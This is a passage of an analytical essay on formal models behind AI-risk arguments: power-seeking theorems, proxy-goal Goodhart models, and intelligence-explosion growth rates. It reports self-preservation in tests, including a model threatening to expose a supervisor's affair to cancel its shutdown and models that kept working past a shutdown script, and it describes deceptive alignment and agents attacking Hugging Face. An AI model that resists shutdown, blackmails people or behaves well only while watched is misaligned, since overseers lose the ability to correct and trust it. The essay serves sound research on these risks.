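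One could try to fill the gap by arguing that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take all the resources it can and disable anyone who might interfere. Thorstad replies that agents, like people, can want options to different degrees. He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The formal definition of power doesn't fill the gap either. An agent has power in that sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

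The charge fairly describes what the theorem proves, but it is harsh on Turner and colleagues, who called the step to resources a conjecture. It applies better to people who cite the theorem as proof that AI systems would seek power over humans. Biologists similarly cited Grafen's model as a vindication of Zahavi. Still, the theorem does support part of the claim about pursuit. An optimal policy is at least as good as every available alternative, so a proof about optimal policies concerns what agents would do, not only what would be useful to them. The proof concerns only a modest act, though, which is staying out of one particular state.

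### Shuffled goals and trained goals

His remaining objection is that we can infer little about an actual agent from a fact about shuffled goals. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even though most shuffles of its values would favour something else. To predict behaviour from the count, we have to assume that the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values.

Thorstad doubts this and gives a human example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The only way to shuffle these numbers is to swap them, which makes robbery the better choice. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most shuffles favour a crime. But listing more crimes does not make anyone more likely to become a criminal. Upbringing does not assign values at random, and Thorstad thinks that training an intelligent agent does not either.

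Turner and colleagues anticipated the problem. They noted that they count all shuffles equally, although some are more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad's own evidence that training works is thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies and rejected giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This suggests that the model understands ordinary morality. But Carlsmith's argument is about what agents want, and an agent could understand morality without being motivated by it. A better test would be to observe what AI agents do when they can act.

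### Theorems about trained agents

In 2022 Turner pointed out another difficulty, that a trained agent may not try to maximize the reward it was trained on. Turner and Tadepalli extended the theory beyond optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers decision procedures that are "retargetable". Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choice from one set of options to another. If more changes lead towards a set than away from it, the procedure will tend to choose from that set. They report that many kinds of procedures meet this condition, including some that learn from experience, and apply the result to learning in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

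This addresses the objection that real systems are not optimal. But the result is still a count of possible goals, so it doesn't settle Thorstad's question about which goals training produces.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) took up that question in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider all the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent has learned one of them. For example, researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

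Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states that it never visited in training. Training puts no limit on the rewards of these new states, so we can shuffle them freely and the agent's behaviour in training remains optimal. The proof pairs goals that favour shutdown with goals that do not:

1. Take a goal that makes shutdown the best choice. Say that γ is 0.9, that shutdown has a reward of 8, and that four new rooms have rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.
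2. In this model shutdown pays only once, but the agent can collect a room's reward again at every step. The best room is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent shuts down.
3. Swap the rewards of shutdown and one of the rooms. That room is now worth 80, and shutdown at most 0.5, so the agent goes to the room.
4. Do the same with each of the other rooms. Every goal that favours shutdown gives four different goals that do not.

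With n such rooms, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training, or 4 in 5 when n is 4. The share may be higher because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. If shutdown had a reward of 8 and a room had a reward of 1, the agent would still choose the room, which is worth 10 over time.

This is an advance, because training now restricts which goals the agent can have. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent's goal is a random draw from those that remain, and they list this among the assumptions they would like others to examine or relax. Thorstad's objection therefore still applies, though only to states the agent has not met. For example, infinitely many reward functions fitted the CoinRun agent's training, including bizarre ones, but the agent carried on doing something simple that had worked before, rather than behaving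 as if it had picked one at random.

If goals carry over to new situations in a regular way, the result could be better or worse than a random draw. Thorstad expects a capable agent with broad training to learn roughly what people intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect the opposite. It argues that an agent with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. The agent would earn high rewards in training, and those rewards would reinforce the goals behind its behaviour. Once the agent noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. Neither argument depends on a random draw, so the shuffling theorems cannot show which is right.

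### What random desires would favour

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires picked at random from all possible desires and acts rationally on them. He then looks for choices that Sia is more likely to make than chance would suggest, meaning with a probability above 1/n when there are n options.

Desires that do not lead an agent to seek power are easy to find. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, she should go to the shop, since hoarding resources would delay her. More generally, Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. Rationality alone therefore rules out neither act, but this doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which concerns what is likely.

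He does find three biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, that preserve her present desires, and that give her more choices later. To illustrate the first, suppose that she can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that her desire for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two numbers, which is seldom very high, so it is the best option only 29 per cent of the time. A and B are each best about 35 per cent of the time, so the bias in this example is small.

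Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or resources. A bias towards having more choices later may overlap with seeking these things in some decisions, but the two are not the same. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. He also concludes that careful empirical work would reveal more about the dangers than speculation can.

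Other philosophers reject even what Gallow accepts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* asks what it means for an act to "promote" a goal, a question that comes before the mathematics. It considers two kinds of answer from the philosophical literature and finds neither adequate for Bostrom's argument.

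### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks that Bostrom's idea contains "a non-trivial grain of truth" and tries to state it without the special assumptions of reinforcement learning. His agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. At each point it has a set of attainable lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about by following some plan. The agent has more power when this set is wider.

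He also assumes as little as he can about the agent's goals. Its preferences come from a random process that favours no outcome over another and can produce any preferences except indifference to everything. The agent maximizes expected utility and chooses at random between equally good options.

"Wider" can mean several things, and the results depend on which meaning we choose.

| The more powerful position offers | The random agent's choice between the two |
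|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other offers, and more | More likely than not the powerful one |
| Every lottery that the other offers, with room to improve on each in any direction | Certainly the powerful one |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | The powerful one at least half the time |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in any direction | More likely than not the powerful one |

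An example of the top row is an agent choosing between a position that offers only outcome A and one that offers A or B. If the agent prefers B, it takes the position with both. If it prefers A, it is indifferent and tosses a coin. If the two preferences are equally likely and ties are ruled out, it therefore chooses more power 75 per cent of the time. The second row covers resources such as money or computing power, to the extent that they improve the agent's chances of success whatever it wants. The agent would even take a small enough risk to get more power of this kind.

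Survival fits this scheme too. A dead agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival can only add options. This doesn't contradict Gallow, because Tarsney's result covers only survival that requires giving nothing up, and he accepts that most real choices, if not all, involve trade-offs. In those choices, each option offers something the other lacks, so the top two rows of the table do not apply.

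One might hope for a single scale of power that ranks every pair of options. Tarsney proves that there isn't one, if the ranking is also supposed to predict what random agents will choose. His example works with any number of outcomes from three upwards. With five, the agent chooses between two powers:

- The power to veto. The agent rules out one outcome, and the other four each have a probability of 1/4.
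- The power to promote. The agent raises the probability of one outcome to 3/7, and the other four each have a probability of 1/7.

An agent that is easy to please gives four of the five outcomes a utility of 1 and the other 0, while an agent that is hard to please gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0.

| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with promotion |
|---|---|---|
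| Easy to please | 1 | 0.86 |
| Hard to please | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The agent that is easy to please wants the veto, so that it can rule out the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one good outcome. A random agent will almost certainly choose the veto if nearly all agents are easy to please, and promotion if nearly all are hard to please. Both situations are consistent with Tarsney's assumptions, so we have to know something about the goals agents tend to have before we can say which power is greater in a sense that predicts behaviour.

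Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty would gain nothing from a veto or a promotion. No expected utility maximizer could prefer another position to this one. Nobody will ever have that much power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

Whether an agent should seek power still depends on its chance of success and what it can expect otherwise. Suppose that success would give an agent its best outcome, worth 1, and failure its worst, worth 0. If it can expect 0.3 without seeking power, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 30 per cent. If it can expect 0.9, it should try only if its chance is above 90 per cent. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about superhuman agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents in a world like the present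 one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot aspire to such power and seeking power is risky.

### Power to achieve goals and power over people

The formal work was most useful for exposing an ambiguity in the word "power". Carlsmith's premises are about power over people. Turner and colleagues measure how well an agent could achieve a range of goals, and Tarsney measures how far it could influence what happens. In both formal senses, one agent can gain power without another losing it. In Tarsney's example, some friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way, which is the case that worries people about AI. But he leaves the exact conditions to future work, and Turner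 and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

The theorems also made the premise about where an agent's goals come from central to the argument. The probability that an agent resists shutdown depends heavily on that premise. Suppose that, with probability q, training gives an agent a goal that makes it accept shutdown, and that otherwise its goal is drawn at random, as in the count above. The agent then resists shutdown with probability 0.8 × (1 − q) if there are four rooms and 0.999 × (1 − q) if there are 999.

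| Chance that training works (q) | Chance of resistance, 4 rooms | Chance of resistance, 999 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 1% |

The theorems address the difference between the last two columns, which is small once training usually works. The difference between the rows is much larger and depends on a fact about training that shuffling rewards cannot reveal. Carlsmith already had a premise about the difficulty of alignment, so the theorems did not discover the issue. But Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney all find that Bostrom's thesis, which many thought required few assumptions about what AI agents want, predicts little without such assumptions. Tarsney makes an exception for agents within reach of near-absolute power.

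They disagree about what this implies about the risk. Thorstad wants a positive argument that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and thinks the policies now based on this worry need a stronger case than anyone has made. Tarsney does not defend the whole argument and is unsure how hard alignment will be, but he points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Many people would say the same of the figures in the bottom row, because nobody could undo the harm.

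## Proxy goals and the intelligence explosion: what models of two other AI arguments show

The power-seeking theorems leave open where an agent's goals come from. Another argument about AI risk starts with the people who supply them. Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so designers give an AI system a proxy, a goal that covers only part of it. A capable system may then sacrifice whatever the proxy omits. In the Greek story, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because this included his food. Goodhart's law is the milder claim that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it as a target.

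### When an incomplete goal does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when pursuing a proxy goal is worse than doing nothing. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise indefinitely. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L, and the robot raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

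Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, whose sum cannot exceed 10. The person's true utility is √x + √y, but the proxy is √x.

| State (x, y) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (8, 2) | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

From (2, 2) to (8, 2) the robot uses spare resources, so the proxy and the true utility rise together. After that it can increase x only by reducing y, and true utility falls while the proxy keeps rising. Even so, the final state is better than the initial one. The robot has done harm only compared with stopping at (8, 2) or with the best possible state, (5, 5), where true utility is 4.47.

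Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in one state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If any y remained, the robot could give up a little of it for a little more x. How bad this is depends on what the minimum is. In the example, y cannot fall below zero, and a person with no y still has a utility of √10.

Now suppose that x and y are bank balances, which can be negative, and that true utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). Utility is always negative, and closer to zero is better. More money in either account always helps, but a debt hurts much more than savings of the same size help. Utility rises from −0.27 at (2, 2) to −0.14 at (8, 2). It then falls to −1 at (10, 0), −20 at (13, −3) and −403 at (16, −6), and it keeps falling without limit unless the bank stops lending.

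The main theorem gives the two conditions for unlimited losses from any incomplete proxy. First, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Second, the minimum of some attribute omitted from the proxy must be low enough. The bank balances meet the first condition. They would not if utility were the total, x + y, because the robot could then move money from y to x forever without lowering utility.

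The theorem holds for every route the robot might take, so nobody has to know how the robot works. But it depends heavily on other assumptions. First, the proxy has to ignore some attributes completely. If the proxy in the banking example gave y a tenth of its proper weight, the robot would stop at about (6.15, 3.85), where true utility is −0.02, better than at the start and close to the best possible. Second, the attributes have to compete for resources. A robot that maximized a farm's harvests over many years would look after the soil even if nobody had mentioned soil. Third, the robot has to pursue one fixed proxy to the limit. The theorem also does not show how soon the losses begin.

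### Restraining the robot or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are. In the first example it would then stop at (8, 2).

The other is to keep revising the proxy. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. A robot that maximizes only revenue and engagement will end near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), with a utility of only about 14.1.

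Suppose instead that the designers combine the two remedies. They first tell the robot to maximize revenue plus diversity and leave the rest alone, which leads to (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. Then they tell it to maximize engagement plus well-being, which leads to (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20, the best possible. At each step the proxy contains the attribute whose increase would add the most utility per unit of resources and the one whose increase would add the least. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure reaches the best outcome under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility function and the constraint.

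In practice, both remedies are hard to apply. A robot can leave the omitted attributes alone only if it can tell what they are, and there may be very many. To revise the proxy, people must know what matters most in the current state. If the robot may also affect what the proxy omits, it must not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. If it may destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The robot must also let people change its goal, and the arguments about power-seeking give reasons to doubt that it would.

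Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, add that repeatedly correcting a system can give it another proxy goal. If people keep training it on their own feedback, it may learn to maximize their approval over the long run.

Kovarik and colleagues mention later work on the problem in other settings. Leo Gao and colleagues measured how strongly Goodhart's law affects a particular machine-learning system, and Jacek Karwowski and colleagues studied a related problem in Markov decision processes, the framework of the power-seeking theorems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares designing reward functions to the economist's problem of paying an agent whose actions the employer cannot fully observe. There too, rewarding what is measurable can lead the agent away from what the employer wants.

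### What a model must contain to test an argument

None of these models contains an AI system that kills everyone. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need to test an extreme form of the argument, which they call the weak version of extinction-level Goodhart's law. According to this hypothesis, almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true.

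They explain their method with a story in which Alice builds a rocket and points it straight at the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob agree to settle the disagreement with a model. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless for this, however accurate it is about fuel or air resistance. Although a flat drawing in which the Moon moves sideways is inaccurate in many ways, it is much more useful.

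The model also has to include the Moon's size. The Moon moves about 1 kilometre a second and has a radius of about 1,740 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at its centre has to arrive within 29 minutes to hit it. The Moon is 384,000 kilometres away, so the rocket would have to travel at more than 200 kilometres a second, far faster than any ordinary rocket. Bob's argument is therefore good. *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?* (Kovarik and Mattsson, 2024) gives a longer version of the story and points out that such a model tests only Bob's argument, not whether the rocket will miss. The rocket could explode soon after launch, or hit the Moon for a reason that neither person in the story has considered.

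Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to an argument that AI poses an extinction risk. The table lists the argument's four steps, what a model must contain to test each step, and an example of a model that lacks it.

| Step of the argument | What the model needs | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values exactly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" consist of simpler things | A model with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
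| A wrong goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre with fixed furniture |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe |
| A powerful agent gets round restrictions | At least one of four ways to do so | A model of the Earth in the video game Minecraft |

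The four ways in the last row are to act through other agents that respond flexibly, to make copies of itself, to tamper with restrictions that are physically part of its world, and to do something its designers did not foresee.

Somebody must also have designed or chosen the model to be reasonably accurate about its subject. Chess is a good model of a game of chess but not of a medieval war. If the aim is a proof, a team of outstanding experts must also be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is near-optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some forms of poker meet this condition, but the real world does not.

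### Why meeting every condition may defeat the mathematics

Each condition seems to make a model more complicated. A model that represented a human as 300 parts, each present or absent, would have 2^300, or about 10^90, possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A model with a huge number of states can still be solvable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has infinitely many, but they can solve it because each attribute is a single number and one constraint connects them all. A model of an agent that can take the 300 parts to pieces, copy itself and manipulate the people around it cannot be simplified in this way. Kovarik and colleagues do not prove that a solvable model cannot meet the other conditions, but none of their examples of those conditions is solvable.

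Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fails in the opposite way. It treats the well-being of a community as a basic quantity, so nobody has to work out how to define it. The robot has no other agents to manipulate, and when people switch it off, it stays off. The model therefore tests whether omitting something from a goal can be very harmful, but not the whole argument for extinction. A model that leaves out mechanisms such as manipulation and resistance to shutdown could not refute that argument either, because an AI in it might be harmless only because it has no way to do harm.

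A decisive experiment would be too dangerous to run in place of a proof, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to determine whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

They also concede that a model nobody can solve may still be a good place for experiments, and that the hypothesis assumes unlimited optimization, which may be impossible. They add that researchers might divide the argument into parts and study each with a simpler model. In a comment on the longer version, Nathan Helm-Burger makes a similar proposal, that people say which model applies if two assumptions hold, which applies if only one does, and how likely each case is, instead of defending a single model.

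Dividing the argument seems the most promising reply, since biologists learned a great deal from models of a single inference. But it works only if the parts can be studied separately. In Taylor's model of altruism, the effects of relatedness and competition cancel, which a biologist who modeled each one alone might never have discovered. In the argument for extinction, the harm from a badly specified goal depends on how easily people can correct it, so at least those two parts belong in the same model.

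### From Good's argument to a number

Another old argument, about how quickly AI might improve, comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, it could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, with AI improving AI at an accelerating pace. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumed each machine could build a better one.

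Even with that assumption stated, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some test, and later machines improve on their predecessors by 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. Each is better than the last, but none reaches 200. The argument also needs a premise about how much harder each improvement is than the one before.

Economists who study innovation measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input, the total amount of research ever done, doubles once. Software efficiency is how much AI work the same hardware can do. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the hardware is fixed.

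1. To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 2, that is 1.41.
2. Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After a doubling, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research each month.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

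The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 16.2 months | 174 months |

In this model, Good's claim is right if r is above 1 and wrong if r is below 1. Like Williams's hypothesis about ageing, the claim depends on a condition that the verbal argument left out.

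*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) writes r as λ/β, where λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The formula above assumes λ is 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate some of one another's work, the doubling times change more gradually, but the dividing line is still r = 1.

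### Estimates of r

r is easiest to estimate when research input and software efficiency have both grown steadily, because it is then the ratio of their growth rates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that each has tripled every year, which makes r equal to ln 3/ln 3, or 1. But they also list other published estimates of the growth in efficiency. The table shows the value of r that each implies if research input triples every year. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training a language model.

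| Estimated yearly growth in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (all of development) | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all of development) | 2.10 |

The published estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1. Research input is uncertain too. If it had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.6.

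Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that this is substantially uncertain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an earlier study of software research by Ege Erdil and colleagues as consistent with such acceleration but inconclusive.

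All these estimates come from periods when humans did most of the research. AI systems do not yet do all of it. According to Chan and colleagues, the company Anthropic reports that AI did 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask what it would take for progress to accelerate now, with humans still involved and their number and the hardware fixed. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

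(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

The first quantity is r. Capability is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the third quantity at about 6.5, from the relation between this score and the computing power used in training. If r is 1, the second quantity has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

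They estimate the actual effect at about 9 per cent per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was roughly nil, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true effect may be smaller. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but that the effect of each point seems to be growing.

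The comparison depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate, 1.9, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 8 per cent, just below the estimated effect. With r at 0.7, it would be about 22 per cent. These figures are too rough for a difference of one percentage point to mean much, but the choice of r can change whether the estimated effect reaches the threshold. Chan and colleagues accept that the threshold has not yet been reached and think newer systems are probably approaching it.

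### Bottlenecks

A high r is not enough for an explosion if research also needs something that AI researchers cannot supply. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that the case for an explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. His reasons for doubt include diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

Computing power is the bottleneck that researchers discuss most. AI systems might propose thousands of ideas but have too few chips to test them. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to, because researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments what will work at a larger scale.

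Better software may also need larger training runs to be useful. Modellers often assume that capability is A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute, the computing used to train a model. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100 under both formulas. Raising A further, to 1,000, raises capability to 10,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 100 under the second.

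Software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which is some evidence for a weaker version of the second formula. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because their supply of chips kept growing. If that supply stopped growing, AI systems might look for different methods.

Tasks that are hard to automate could have a similar effect. If training consists of two equally costly processes, and AI makes one ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45 per cent. If AI makes it a thousand times cheaper, the total falls by only about 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce temporary spurts of growth. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress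 after spending a few thousand dollars, while returns to human labour declined more slowly.

Work by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, both co-authors of Chan's paper, gives some reasons to think that bottlenecks might not rule out an intelligence explosion. Davidson, with Basil Halperin and others, modelled software and hardware research together. As Chan and colleagues describe it, sufficiently fast automation of both could produce an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Higher output could also pay for more chips and data, though these economic effects would be slower than improvements in software because factories take years to build. Ord reports that Eth and Davidson considered in 2025 what would happen if AI systems also shortened the training of their successors, which can now take three months or more.

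### Accelerating progress without a singularity

If r is 2 in the table above, the doubling times add up to about 41 months, so the model predicts infinitely many doublings within that time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. Modellers expect the equations to fail before then, just as exponential growth in an animal population eventually ends.

Ord also shows that the prediction of infinite growth depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, researchers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. He calls the time this takes the "generation time". If it can never fall below some minimum, such as a week, there are only finitely many generations in any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability remains finite however fast it grows. For infinite growth, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero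 quickly enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite period.

Progress could still accelerate enormously. If capability starts at 10 and each generation squares it, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100,000,000, even if every generation takes a year. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion may mean different things by the term. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues define it as years of progress in months or less. Ord's result counts against an explosion in the first sense but not in the second.

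Ord also points out that most of these models are about efficiency, whereas Good's argument was about more intelligent machines. In the model with r, AI systems come to need less compute to run, so there are more of them, but none becomes cleverer. This could be another case of premise shifting, but Ord thinks the efficiency models may give a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on intelligence if that helped more. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making software more efficient, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

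r and the bottlenecks are things that researchers could measure, at least in principle. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They note that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Research input may therefore now be growing faster than the threefold a year they assumed, and if software progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than their estimate. Outsiders cannot work out how much lower without figures that the companies have not published.

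## Do the conditions that made modelling useful hold for arguments about AI?

Researchers who disagree about an intelligence explosion can at least agree on what r means and what data would reveal it. Other disputes about AI risk are harder to settle. Evolutionary biologists settled some arguments with models partly because they accepted the same accounting rules, could check many of their premises by observation, mostly agreed on their concepts, and tried out different assumptions in each other's models. The table compares three fields on these conditions. Its entries are judgements based on cases in each field, not measurements.

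| Condition | Evolutionary biology | Psychology | Arguments about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting rules that all sides accept | Several, such as one mother and one father for every offspring | Few | Some, but none about what AI agents will want |
| Premises that researchers can observe | Many, though often slowly | Many, through measures that are themselves disputed | Some, in existing systems |
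| Agreed concepts | Mostly, as with births and deaths | Often not, as with "stress" | Often not, as with "power" |
| Varying each other's assumptions | An old habit, though corrections can take decades to spread | Mostly recent, outside a few specialities | Recent, and mostly among a few theorists |

Arguments about AI have some accounting rules. A company cannot use the same chip for two jobs at once, and the probability that six events all happen cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. The rule about mothers and fathers contradicted a specific claim about deserting males, but no comparable rule contradicts or supports the claim that AI agents will seek power.

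Even the word "shutdown" causes difficulty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button and don't try to prevent or cause the button press. This would rule out an agent that asks for its own shutdown before it does great harm. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing the press because such an agent is behaving well.

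### Do AI agents resist being shut down?

Researchers can check some premises about AI by testing existing systems. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Claude 4 a set of fictional emails. The emails implied that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

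The most thorough study that Thorstad found is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

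These rates could reflect a drive to survive, but the models also had an unfinished task and no instruction to let the shutdown happen. When Schlatter and colleagues added such an instruction, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3. In Grok 4 it was still 72 per cent, and it was 67 per cent when they specified that the instruction applied even if the task was left unfinished. It fell to 2 per cent only when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

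A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models with still clearer instructions. The models stopped resisting when the team explained that complying meant carrying on and requesting the next problem. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which should have made them resist more if they were trying to survive. Confusion about conflicting instructions therefore explains these results better than a drive to survive, although a model that recognized the test might also have complied.

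Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future systems probably will too unless developers intervene. He doubts that this tells us much about an agent whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Schlatter's experiment was a single study of a single task, and nothing in it would have caused serious harm. Thorstad also points out that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. But the models that resisted without an explicit instruction were the most capable ones, and even a 2 per cent failure rate would mean about 20 failures in 1,000 shutdowns.

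### What the attack on Hugging Face revealed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let a researcher from Redwood Research and two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spend six days on its premises investigating the attack. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

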